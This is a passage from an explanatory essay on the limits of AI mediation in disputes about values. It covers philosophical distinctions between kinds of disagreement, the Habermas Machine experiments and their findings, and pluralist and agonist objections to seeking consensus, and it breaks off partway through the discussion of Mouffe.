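# The limits of AI mediation in disagreements about values

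## What people disagree about and what a mediator does

AI mediation is the use of an artificial intelligence system to help people who disagree reach a shared statement, a decision or a deal. Like a human mediator, the system takes in the parties' views, poses questions and proposes wording or terms. Most current systems run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can process hundreds of written opinions and draft a response within minutes.

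Human mediators have long worked on disputes over pay, property and working hours, where a settlement can give each side part of what it wants. Disputes about right and wrong are harder, and people who study AI mediation disagree about what it should attempt in them. Some think AI can find common ground that the parties have missed. Others think consensus is the wrong aim. Still others think people should agree on what to do without trying to agree on values. Judging between these positions requires knowing what a group disagrees about, and what looks like one dispute usually contains several.

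### Facts, interests and values

In an invented case, a panel of twelve citizens must advise the parliament of a small country on an assisted dying bill. The bill would let doctors prescribe a lethal drug to adults who request it and have less than six months to live. Two doctors would have to approve each request, and the patient would have to wait two weeks. Ruth, a retired hospice nurse, opposes the bill. Daniel, whose father died slowly of motor neurone disease, supports it. The other ten hold views between theirs.

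Part of their argument is about whether the safeguards work. Ruth expects that two doctors who barely know the patient will miss depression, or pressure from a relative who stands to inherit. Daniel expects them to notice. This disagreement is factual, and evidence could in principle settle it, such as records from countries where assisted dying is already legal. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson called this kind of disagreement "disagreement in belief". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, it occurs when people's beliefs cannot all be true and at least one of the people wants to bring those beliefs into agreement.

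Stevenson contrasted this with disagreement in attitude, where people have desires, feelings or plans that cannot all be satisfied together. One of his examples is a boy who accepts everything his mother tells him about the dangers of football but wants to play anyway. Another is two friends who want to dine together, one at a restaurant with music and the other somewhere quiet. The category is broad enough to include both choosing a restaurant and deciding whether a doctor may help a patient die, and a mediator needs to distinguish between such cases.

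Sociologists and psychologists of conflict distinguish conflicts of interest from disagreements about values. Aubert's *Competition and dissensus* (1963) gave an early version of this distinction, and Druckman and Zechmeister's *Conflict of interest and value dissensus* (1973) defined a conflict of interest as one over the distribution of a scarce resource. On the panel, the conflict of interest is about who pays for care. The hospices are short of beds, families lose wages when they nurse someone at home, and the younger members do not want a higher health levy. People can trade these goods against each other. A member who dislikes the levy might accept a small rise if the money went to home nursing, which would spare his own family.

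Even if the panel agreed about the safeguards and found the money, Ruth and Daniel would still disagree. Ruth holds that human life is sacred and that nobody may deliberately end one, even their own. Daniel holds that a dying adult has the right to decide how and when to die. This is a value disagreement, one about what is right or what matters most, and it can remain when people agree on the facts. In *Between a rock and a hard place*, a thesis on mediating such conflicts, the psychologist Illes (2021) explains that they feel so personal because people define themselves partly by their values, so a challenge to a value also challenges their picture of themselves as good.

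### Sacred values and deep disagreement

People will bargain over some values but not over sacred values, which they refuse to trade for money or other material goods. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) gives a stronger definition, in which a moral community treats a sacred value as infinitely important and rules out even weighing it against ordinary goods. They call an exchange of a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off. On their account, even considering the exchange is an offence, because a person who puts a price on a friendship has stopped acting as a friend.

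A sacred value need not be religious. Tetlock and colleagues' examples include racial equality and the radical libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy, so Daniel may hold a sacred value just as Ruth does. If another member offered Ruth ten new hospice beds for her vote, she would probably see it as an attempted bribe, and Daniel might feel the same about a tax cut offered in return for the right to choose. By the test in Scientific American, even a strong conviction is not sacred if the person would compromise it in rare cases. Tetlock and colleagues add that a community may declare that it won't trade a value, but people's actual choices may not match that declaration. A mediator who treats the refusal as a bluff, however, risks causing the offence that the theory predicts.

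Deep disagreement is a separate idea from sacredness, and concerns argument rather than trade. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, the philosopher Fogelin (2005) argued that ordinary arguments work because the parties share a large background that neither of them mentions. Two people who argue about the order of their errands both want the ice cream to stay frozen, and two baseball fans who disagree about a player's record both trust the record book. A disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash between "framework propositions", the background commitments that normally determine what counts as a reason. Fogelin concluded that in such cases the conditions for arguing are absent.

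Fogelin noted that a dispute can be heated without being deep, and can go on forever simply because one party is stubborn. His first example of a deep disagreement is abortion, where the two sides can agree on when the heartbeat begins, and even on the sanctity of human life, and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. The invented panel's dispute differs in one respect, since nobody on the panel doubts that the dying patient is a person. Ruth and Daniel disagree about whether a person's life belongs to them in a way that allows them to give it up. Ruth's answer is tied to her beliefs about God, suffering and what nurses are for. Fogelin thought that framework propositions typically come in whole systems like this, so he did not expect much from stating them openly and discussing them one at a time.

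*Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) describes two ways philosophers have since read Fogelin's pessimism. On the first reading, framework principles by their nature make rational argument impossible. The philosopher Richard Feldman read Fogelin this way and denied that such principles have this special standing. On the second, argument can fail because the particular people in the dispute lack common ground. If the first reading is right, no mediator can argue the parties out of their disagreement, but if the second is right, a mediator might find common ground they had overlooked. Fogelin accepted that people who differ wildly on one subject can reason together well on others. He also cautioned that the existence of deep disagreements does not mean they are common.

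### Why the lines blur

Most real disputes involve disagreements in both belief and attitude. Stevenson's standard example is a wage negotiation in which the union wants higher pay and the company does not, and the two also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford. He thought almost all moral disputes were mixed in this way. Attitudes also determine which facts people dispute, according to a summary of his argument from Oxford University Press. Ruth, for example, has studied the failures of safeguards abroad because she opposes the bill, and those failures may not be why she opposes it.

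A rough test is to imagine one factual question settled and ask whether the person would change position. If Ruth would drop her objection given perfect safeguards, it was factual. If she would still vote no, the panel could study the evidence for a month without changing her mind. Some of the other ten members may well answer differently, because many moral disputes rest on facts. In *Moral Disagreement*, the philosopher Tersman (2021) cites the death penalty, which people often disagree about because they hold different beliefs about its effects.

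Interests and values also influence each other. Druckman and Zechmeister proposed that conflicts intensify when the parties derive their positions on interests from their values. A mediator could treat hospice beds as a budget item to trade, but Ruth also sees them as part of how a decent country treats its dying, so for her a cut is a moral matter. In the other direction, Tersman mentions the suggestion that people resist a plausible moral view when it would condemn something they want to do.

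Language adds a further difficulty because moral words, on Stevenson's account, express approval or disapproval as well as describing things. Ruth and Daniel both want people to die with dignity, and both mean the word as praise. But Ruth is describing a death with good care, free of pain, among people who do not treat the patient as a burden, while Daniel is describing a death that the patient controls. Stevenson called giving such a word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its approving force a "persuasive definition". Whoever drafts a text for the panel will have to decide whether to use the word, and in whose sense.

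Philosophers have long disagreed about whether value questions have correct answers. Illes defines value conflicts as disagreements on issues with no distinct correct answer, which is a convenient working definition but assumes an answer to that dispute. Moral realists, as Tersman explains, hold that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, so if Ruth says assisted dying is wrong and Daniel denies it, one of them is mistaken. Non-cognitivists such as Stevenson hold that Ruth and Daniel have opposed attitudes rather than opposed beliefs. Many relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a group or a person. The crux is what Tersman calls radical disagreement, which would survive even if everyone were fully informed, unbiased and clear-headed. How much of it exists is largely an empirical question that nobody has settled.

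A mediator can do a lot without settling whether there are moral facts, since philosophers on every side recognise the same typical cases of moral disagreement and agree that these usually involve clashing desires. But the answer affects what counts as success. A realist can regard a group that agrees on the wrong view as worse off than one that stays divided. A non-cognitivist can also object to that agreement, but not on the ground that the group has missed a moral fact.

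### What mediators do

A mediator is an independent third party who guides communication between people in conflict towards a solution they accept. Unlike a judge, a mediator normally has no power to impose one. Illes describes three stages. During the intake, the mediator explores the issue, checks who else is involved and classifies the conflict. In the mediation proper, each party gives its version, the mediator lists the preferences and checks the list with them, and the parties negotiate. The last stage is a signed agreement. The mediator's early classification affects the rest of the process, so a mediator who treats the assisted dying dispute as a question of health budgets will run a different process from one who treats it as a question of conscience.

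Mediators also differ in how much they keep the parties together. In a joint session, everyone talks in the same room. Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy, in *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, define a caucus as a private meeting between mediator and disputant. In caucus mediation, the parties talk to the mediator in these meetings and don't deal directly with each other. The Program on Negotiation's *Shuttle Diplomacy in Mediation* describes how the mediator Stephen Goldberg handled a dispute among the departments of one company. Goldberg met each department alone and asked which of its demands mattered most. He learned, for instance, that the engineers could do without certain features of a proposed technology. He then tested possible exchanges in private, and brought everyone together only when he had a package that protected what each department cared about most.

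When a mediator meets each side separately, people will admit to flexibility that they would never show an opponent, but only the mediator sees the whole picture. The Program on Negotiation reports that critics of this method think it gives mediators too much influence and that joint sessions do more for transparency and mutual understanding. Defenders reply that in very bitter disputes the parties may not speak openly in front of each other at all.

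Mediators also differ in how hard they push. A facilitative mediator asks questions, summarises and keeps order, but leaves the proposals to the parties. A directive mediator assesses the proposals, recommends terms and may press people to accept them. Illes interviewed nineteen professional mediators about value conflicts, and they described sixty-six techniques, including warning the parties about the cost of going to court and showing anger. Mediators themselves thought some of the techniques in use might backfire. The legal scholar John Lande argues that the standard models of mediation are too rigid and rest on false dichotomies, and that in practice mediators make a series of judgments to fit the case. "Facilitative" and "directive" are best seen as two ends of a range, and a mediator may move along it several times in an afternoon.

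### The jobs given to AI

MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* explains how the negotiation researchers Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch sort the uses of AI by its position relative to the parties. AI can sit in front of a party and bargain for it, beside a party as a coach, behind a party as support for its team, or between the parties as a mediator. Each seat gives the AI a different amount of authority. Developers have given AI three main jobs in disputes among groups and between opponents.

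One form of AI mediation is drafting. Each participant writes down an opinion, and the system produces one or more group statements meant to express what the members can jointly endorse. The participants rate or rank the drafts, and an aggregation rule combines their answers to choose a winner. The best-known system of this type is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. Drafting is a form of caucus mediation, because Ruth and Daniel would each deal with the machine and need never speak to each other. It is also partly directive, because the system proposes the words.

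Another job is to facilitate a live discussion. The AI summarises what people have said, asks questions and prompts quiet members to speak. The members still hear one another, so they can object immediately if they notice that a summary leaves out their point.

The remaining job is making deals, where an AI mediator can carry offers between two sides and look for exchanges that suit both, as Goldberg did. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) deals with autonomous agents that negotiate on behalf of people or firms. Such an agent takes a side and so is not a mediator, but both uses rest on the assumption that the parties want things they are willing to exchange. That assumption fits the panel's argument about the health levy far better than it fits the argument between Ruth and Daniel.

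### Four ways a dispute can end

One side may be persuaded. Daniel might read the evidence on safeguards and decide that the bill is too dangerous, or Ruth might come to think that her principle allows exceptions. Persuasion ends the disagreement itself, at least for the person who changes position, and it can result from good reasons or from pressure and clever wording.

The panel may instead reach a compromise, in which each side gives something up and neither changes its view of what is right. In *The morality in/of compromise*, Nachi treats compromise as both a procedure and the solution it aims to reach. The panel might recommend a narrower bill, with a limit of three months instead of six, a right for any doctor or nurse to refuse to take part, and more money for hospices. Ruth would still think the law wrong, but she would accept it as the least bad one available, and parliament would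 know what to enact.

In an acknowledged disagreement, the panel describes its conflict without resolving it. It reports that it agrees on hospice funding and the need for independent checks, but is split seven to five on the bill because members disagree about whether a person may choose to end their own life. Parliament gets no single recommendation, but it learns what the dispute is about.

A mediator can also smooth over a disagreement with wording that everyone accepts while the conflict about what to do remains. Suppose a system drafts this for the panel: "Every dying person deserves dignity, compassionate care and strong protection from pressure." All twelve members could give it the highest rating, though Ruth would read it as a case for hospices and Daniel as a case for the bill. Vague wording can sometimes be useful. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*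 describes how talk of "costs and benefits" can make an exchange over a sacred value easier to accept. But that wording refers to an actual exchange, and the panel's sentence doesn't propose one. Participants' endorsement, the rating of how far they agree with a statement, could be just as high for this text as for a hard-won compromise. The difference would appear only when a doctor asked whether she was allowed to write the prescription.

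## The case that AI can find real common ground

Optimists about AI mediation hold that divided groups often share more than their members realise, and that the usual ways of arguing keep them from noticing. A mediator that improved the conditions of the argument could then bring out an agreement that the members would recognise as their own, not just a sentence that nobody objects to. The idea goes back to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), after whom the Habermas Machine is named.

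### Why agreement should be possible

Habermas thought speech aims at agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he held that anyone who makes a claim implicitly guarantees that they could give good reasons for it, and the hearer is free to accept or reject it. When Ruth tells Daniel that the assisted dying bill is wrong, she takes on a duty to justify her claim if he asks. Habermas called this communicative action and contrasted it with strategic action, in which people use words to get a result, as Ruth would if she exaggerated the risk of abuse to frighten waverers into voting no.

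When people dispute a claim, they have to stop and argue about the claim itself, which Habermas called discourse. Under his rules, anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. These rules are meant to exclude every influence except the "unforced force of the better argument". Under his discourse principle, a rule of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in such a discussion. A person can apply Kant's test of a moral rule alone, but Habermas wanted people to put their principles to the others and hear their answers.

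The theory offers less hope of agreement about values than it first appears to. From the early 1990s Habermas separated moral questions, which concern what is equally in everyone's interest, from ethical questions about what makes a good life. He expected universal agreement only on the moral ones, and thought that ethical discussions work inside communities that already share values. So Ruth and Daniel would have to agree only on a law that both could accept as fair, not on what a good death is. Ruth could object that the ban on killing is a moral rule, not her private ideal, and then they would also be disagreeing about which kind of question they face. Several philosophers, including Seyla Benhabib and Hilary Putnam, have argued that Habermas could not keep the two kinds of question apart.

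He also did not prove that fair discussion ends in agreement. He tried to use the rules of discourse to derive a stricter principle, that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could freely accept its foreseeable consequences. Almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation works, and he gradually backed away from it. His theory still provides a standard for judging agreements and some reason to hope that people can reach them.

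Real discussions fall well short of his rules. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, October 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues list the usual faults. Some people are heard more than others, some take extreme positions to gain influence, and some say what they think will make them look good or what their side expects. Citizens' assemblies, which bring together a representative group of ordinary people to discuss a public question, are also slow and expensive, and research has found that they sometimes unite opinion and sometimes polarise it. If much of the deadlock comes from these faults rather than from the values themselves, a mediator that removes the faults should leave people closer together, which an experiment can test.

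### From private opinions to a group statement

The DeepMind team first built a simpler system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and asked them, in groups of four or five, to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. A language model turned the opinions into draft statements. A second model, trained on people's ratings, predicted how much each member would agree with each draft. The system combined these predictions into a group score and kept the draft with the highest score. The team could set the score to be the average agreement in the group, the agreement of the least satisfied member, or something in between, but found no reliable difference between the settings.

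About half the questions divided the groups that discussed them. On 40.8% of these divisive questions, the system produced at least one draft that every member at least somewhat agreed with. A draft on speed limits illustrates this kind of agreement. Two members thought the limits were mostly right, though one of them wanted lower limits in built-up areas. A third wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The draft kept the existing limits but added stricter enforcement near schools and a campaign to teach drivers how speed affects fuel use and pollution. This compromise had some substance, although the third member did not get lower limits.

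Bakker and colleagues tested whether such a system just writes pleasant text that would suit anybody by silently leaving one or two members' opinions out of the input. The people left out agreed with the result 0.47 points less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the drafts depended on what the members had written, but the gap is fairly small, which suggests that a good part of the drafts' appeal was general.

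The Habermas Machine keeps most of this design but replaces the group score with an election based on rankings. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains that adding up scores assumes the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's, and that it rewards anyone who exaggerates. Rankings carry less information but avoid both problems.

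A session starts with a question, and the members, usually five of them, spend five minutes writing privately. Each produces a paragraph of about 65 words, typically giving a position and a reason for it. A language model with 70 billion parameters generates sixteen candidate statements from all the paragraphs. A much smaller model, called the personalised reward model, then predicts from each member's paragraph how that member would rank the sixteen. The team had trained it on earlier participants' rankings, split into pairs of statements where the person preferred one to the other. It scores each statement for each person, and the gap between two scores determines its estimate of how likely that person is to prefer the higher-scoring statement.

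The predicted rankings serve as ballots in a simulated election, which is decided by the Schulze method. This method compares the statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no statement does. Suppose the assisted dying panel has three drafts, and five members rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, A, B. A beats B by nine votes to three, B beats C by eight to four, and C beats A by seven to five, so each draft loses to another. The Schulze method also counts indirect wins through a chain of pairwise wins, and the strength of a chain is the smallest winning vote count in it. A beats C through B with a strength of eight, which is more than the seven votes behind C's direct win over A. A also beats B directly with nine votes, which is more than the strength of seven for B's chain to A through C. Draft A therefore wins, and the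 method has in effect set aside the narrowest majority, C's over A.

The team chose this method partly because near-identical candidates do not split the vote under it, which matters when a language model may write sixteen slightly different versions of the same thing. Other voting rules can select different winners from the same ballots.

Up to this point, the system has only predicted how the members would rank the statements. It repeats the procedure until it has several winners, normally four, which are the first statements the members see. The members rate and rank them, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their rankings. Each member then writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to generate revised statements in the same way. The members rank these too, then choose between the best initial statement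 and the best revised one. The process takes about fifteen minutes per question.

*habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session from the study's supplementary material on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsion but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, which no member had suggested. By the end, four of the five members opposed fining people who don't vote, and one still disagreed. This is the kind of common ground the optimists have in mind. Members who disagreed about whether the state may force people to vote could still all want more people to vote.

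The procedure satisfies some of Habermas's rules better than most meetings do. Everyone contributes, each predicted ballot has equal weight, and nobody can interrupt or stare anyone down. It satisfies other rules badly. A member can criticise the group statement but can't question another member's assertion and get an answer. The training also rewards statements that people are likely to endorse, whether or not the better argument persuaded them. And equal weighting treats people equally only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the reward model may make wrong predictions for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English, and the election would then count opinions that those people do not hold.

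### Machine statements against human ones

The *Science* study involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of about six and randomly picked one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received instructions on writing a good group statement and a bonus each time the group preferred theirs. The other members then saw one statement by the human and one by the machine, without having read each other's opinions. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality.

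The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, and people tend to like longer statements, but the difference in endorsement remained when the researchers controlled for length. A panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's texts clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's personal opinion. The raters saw no difference in how fairly the texts summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

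A lead of twelve points over amateurs is modest. The human mediators came from the same pool as the other participants, and each had only one attempt because this experiment had no critique round. A professional would have asked questions and revised the text after hearing objections. The result shows that the task is hard for an untrained person and that the machine does it somewhat better, taking seconds instead of several minutes. Tessler and colleagues emphasize the speed more than the margin.

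Critiques improved the machine's statements. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 68%, 64% and 66% of cases. To test whether people simply favoured whatever came last, especially after working on it, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques and then compared statements made with the critiques against statements made without them. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher. The critiques evidently added information about members' views that was missing from the opening paragraphs, and the machine used it.

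The follow-up paper attributes most of the success to the simulated election. The fine-tuned reward model, with only 1.4 billion parameters, predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger general-purpose model, which the team prompted but did not fine-tune. Both models are now several generations old, so the comparison is a poor guide to what a current system could do with a good prompt. But it suggests that training on what real people endorsed helped more than size alone.

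### Whether opinions moved

People can like a text without changing their minds. To check whether views had changed, the researchers asked participants before and after the session how far they agreed with a plain position, such as "Taxes are too high", and calculated a group agreement index. The index is the gap, in percentage points, between the share who agree and the share who disagree. An evenly split group scores 0 and a unanimous group scores 100. The assisted dying panel, split seven to five, would score about 17.

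After sessions with the Habermas Machine, the index rose by about eight points on average (8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 in the three main experiments). In a group of five, the index rises by forty points when one person changes sides and turns a three-to-two split into four to one, so an average rise of eight is equivalent to about one such switch in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the proportion of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When asked directly, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of discussions and had not changed in 60.3%.

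Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions, with no mediator and no group statement, to test whether learning what others thought was enough to bring people closer. Their index did not change. This is the best evidence for the optimists' view, since these people had much the same information about each other as the mediated groups did. The comparison is imperfect because the groups with the machine also wrote critiques and saw a second set of statements. But the groups with human mediators had no critiques either, and opinions converged to a similar degree in the discussions where the human's statement beat the machine's.

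That last result came from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that a text combining a divided group's views helps people shift their positions, whoever writes it. If so, the benefit comes from caucus mediation, and AI's contribution is to make it cheap enough to use with many more groups.

Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly were also more influenced by the other members' initial positions, which fits the idea that a good statement brings people closer together. But nobody recorded whether they had changed their minds about facts or about values. A member who comes to support a higher minimum wage may have learned that it eliminates fewer jobs than she feared, without any change in her values. The questions were mostly about policy, where facts, interests and values mix. The researchers had also removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, which may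 have excluded some of the most bitter disagreements about values. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a mistake can converge on a statement that repeats it.

### Majorities and minorities

A mediator could raise agreement just by always siding with the majority. In the main experiments, members disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 discussions. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%, so opinion tended to move towards the majority but often moved towards the minority.

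To find out whose views the group statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used a program that converts each text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they drew a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" and measured where every opinion and group statement fell on it. They found that 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' opinions. They then worked out which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched the position of each statement. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements. In the statements revised after the members' critiques, that weight rose to 0.36. It seems that the minority raised most of the objections to the first statements and that the revisions took them into account.

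This measure is rough. A person's position on the line accounted for only about two-fifths of the variation in how they had rated the question. The measure also shows only whether a text leans towards yes or no, so a statement could sit at a fair point on the line and still leave out the argument Ruth cares about most.

Oddly, the revised statements leaned towards minorities, while the members moved towards majorities. The researchers found no sign that members drifted because they saw several statements on the majority's side, since groups that saw more of these statements did not move further towards the majority. Members might also have conformed, working out from the statement where most of the group stood and joining them. But the groups that only read each other's opinions could see where everyone stood and did not move, which counts against the simplest kind of conformity. Tessler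 and colleagues conclude that the content of the statements made the difference. That may be right, but they reached this conclusion by ruling out alternatives and did not test which content persuaded people.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the machine on a group more like the general public, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies. The foundation recruited 200 people who together matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one had no expert testimony or fact-gathering phase. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction, as Habermas's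 theory would suggest.

The group agreement index rose again, and Tessler and colleagues found some evidence of a common shift on five of the nine questions.

| Position | Before | After | Evidence of a common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% agreed | 75% agreed | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% agreed | 51% agreed | Strong |
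| Encourage national pride | 42% agreed | 57% agreed | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% agreed | 85% agreed | Marginal |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% agreed | 80% agreed | Marginal |
| Free universal childcare from birth | 33% opposed | 41% opposed | Not significant |
| Brexit | – | – | No change |
| Retirement age; value of the internet | – | – | No clear shift |

The asylum result is the most striking, since a minority position became a narrow majority on a subject that divides British politics. Prisons and asylum both involve values, such as what wrongdoers deserve and what a country owes to strangers. On Brexit, where people had spent years taking sides, opinions did not shift. An optimist could say that the method works where opinions are still open. But fifteen minutes may also be enough to sway people on subjects they have thought little about, and the change might fade.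 The researchers took their second measurement directly after the discussions, so it cannot show whether the change lasted.

The question-by-question analysis was exploratory, and with nine tests there is a fair chance of finding something by luck. The shifts on prisons and asylum remain statistically significant after a standard correction for this, but the three marginal ones may not. All the groups also used the machine, so no comparison group discussed the same nine questions without it.

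If many separate groups move the same way, the machine might be pushing them. The researchers counted how often its statements fell on the "agree" side of a group's middle opinion, and checked whether groups that received more such statements moved further towards agreement. They found no significant relationship. The estimate suggested a small effect but was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the test makes a large slant of this kind unlikely but cannot rule out a slight one. The shifts were also politically mixed. Easier asylum and fewer prisoners are usually associated with the left, national pride is more often associated with the right, and the slight movement on childcare went against a larger welfare state. Tests like these detect a lean towards yes or no, but a mediator can influence a group in other ways, for instance by its choice of question.

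### What has followed

A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that the *Science* study by Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to understand or respect each other better, so the machine may have found compromise wording without easing the underlying tension. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) tested AI at an earlier stage, in a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the group discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them. Their groups then had better discussions, with fuller justifications and more respect for counterarguments, than groups whose members had reflected alone or not at all. The effect was fairly small (about 0.3 of a standard deviation) but largest where the group disagreed. People who talked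 to the chatbot also reported more empathy for those on the other side and a deeper understanding of their reasons.

That is encouraging for the optimists because it concerns how people regard their opponents, not only which text they will accept. It also relies on people talking to each other afterwards. Talking only to an AI seems to do less. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares 4,088 conversations between Americans and language models with earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens receive balanced briefing material and discuss it together. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the conversations with AI did not. The polls did so without AI-drafted statements, so AI mediation is probably not the only way to bring people closer. In live discussions, an AI facilitator told to stay neutral was associated with small changes of opinion, 0.15 of a point on a five-point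 scale in both studies in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026). Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, found that AI mediators also reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did.

Other researchers have tried to give minorities a firmer guarantee than a favourable average. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else, and propose a condition that they think common ground should meet. Under this condition, if 30% of a group all prefer the same 70% of possible statements to a particular one, that statement cannot win. Even a small group can veto what it likes least, but the smaller the group, the more alternatives its members must agree on. The researchers designed a procedure that, with high probability, finds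 a statement close to meeting this condition, and tested it on preferences that a language model had generated for invented people. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, address the same concern while the statement is being written. Their system searches through possible continuations of the text for a statement that suits the least satisfied participant. By that standard, it did better than the Habermas Machine in tests where software agents stood in for the participants. Neither paper's tests show whether real people would feel better represented.

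The largest hopes are that AI could help many more people deliberate together. James Fishkin argued that it is hard to have mass participation, equal influence and careful discussion all at once, a problem political theorists call a trilemma. A national vote lacks careful discussion, and a citizens' assembly is careful and equal but small. Tessler and colleagues suggest in their follow-up that AI mediation could ease this conflict. A thousand residents could sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and the AI would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. People could read the statements at each level and see what had happened to their own view. This is a proposal, and the groups in the experiments had no more than five people. A study of fifty projects in 22 countries, summarised in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence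 can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), found more modest uses in practice, with governments and civic groups mainly using AI to sort large numbers of comments, translate and answer questions.

*Habermolt* (2026) extends the idea by giving each person an AI representative that carries their view into the discussion, proposes statements and ranks them. This removes most of the work for participants, who would otherwise still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, even with a machine that can combine thousands of opinions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a post on the same project, admits that this process resembles a popularity contest and can favour bland, unobjectionable statements that nobody can use. Tessler and colleagues see the same risk in applying the Habermas Machine to large groups. Its statements were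 informative with five people, but a thousand people have far more objections, and the simplest way to satisfy them all is to leave out whatever they object to.

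## The case that consensus is the wrong aim

Better engineering might fix bland wording, but several philosophers and political theorists have a deeper objection: they think a mediator should not try to produce agreement about values at all. This objection would apply even to a clear, specific statement that every member endorsed. Their reasons differ, and some are stronger than others.

### When good things conflict

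The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997) defended value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine goods, that some of them conflict, and that no master value ranks them all. Liberty can conflict with equality, and justice with mercy. If Berlin was right, Ruth and Daniel can disagree without either being confused or badly informed. The protection of life and control over one's own death may both be real goods, and no law can give full weight to both. In his view, values are more than matters of taste, so whoever loses the vote loses something the winners also have reason to care about.

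In the Noema magazine essay *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers applies this view to AI mediators. Berlin thought politics could maintain only "an uneasy equilibrium" between conflicting values. Wichers concludes that democracy should manage these conflicts openly and let people lose without losing their political standing. The losers can form an opposition, go to court and try to reverse the decision later. She argues that a system that maximises agreement gives them no such standing, because its designers have decided beforehand that agreement is the goal. She also expects it to give dissent too little weight, whatever objective the designers choose.

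Berlin's premise rules out less than Wichers suggests. If two goods conflict, a statement that promises both in full is false, but people can still agree on how much of each to give up. Tessler and colleagues open their follow-up paper with the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s the system took account of how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and whether it ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The process produced a rule for deciding who would wait, though it could not give every patient a kidney, and people could see who lost out under the rule and what they lost.

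The process took twenty years, which Tessler and colleagues treat as its one serious limitation. A kidney formula works if people accept that waiting time, urgency and years of life can all count for something. The assisted dying panel has a harder problem than time, because Ruth does not accept that a patient's wish to die can count against the ban on killing. Pluralism implies that she is giving up a real good, but that does not make her willing to compromise on the ban.

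Some evidence counts against Wichers's prediction about dissent. After the members' critiques, the Habermas Machine's statements gave minority opinions slightly more than their proportionate weight. But that measurement covered only how far a statement leaned towards yes or no, and a statement could lean towards Ruth's view while still presenting a divided panel as united.

### Hiding the losers

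The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe is the best-known defender of agonism, which holds that conflict is a permanent part of politics. In her view, a healthy democracy turns enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She thinks every consensus rests on power and excludes somebody, so declaring a consensus hides the people left out.

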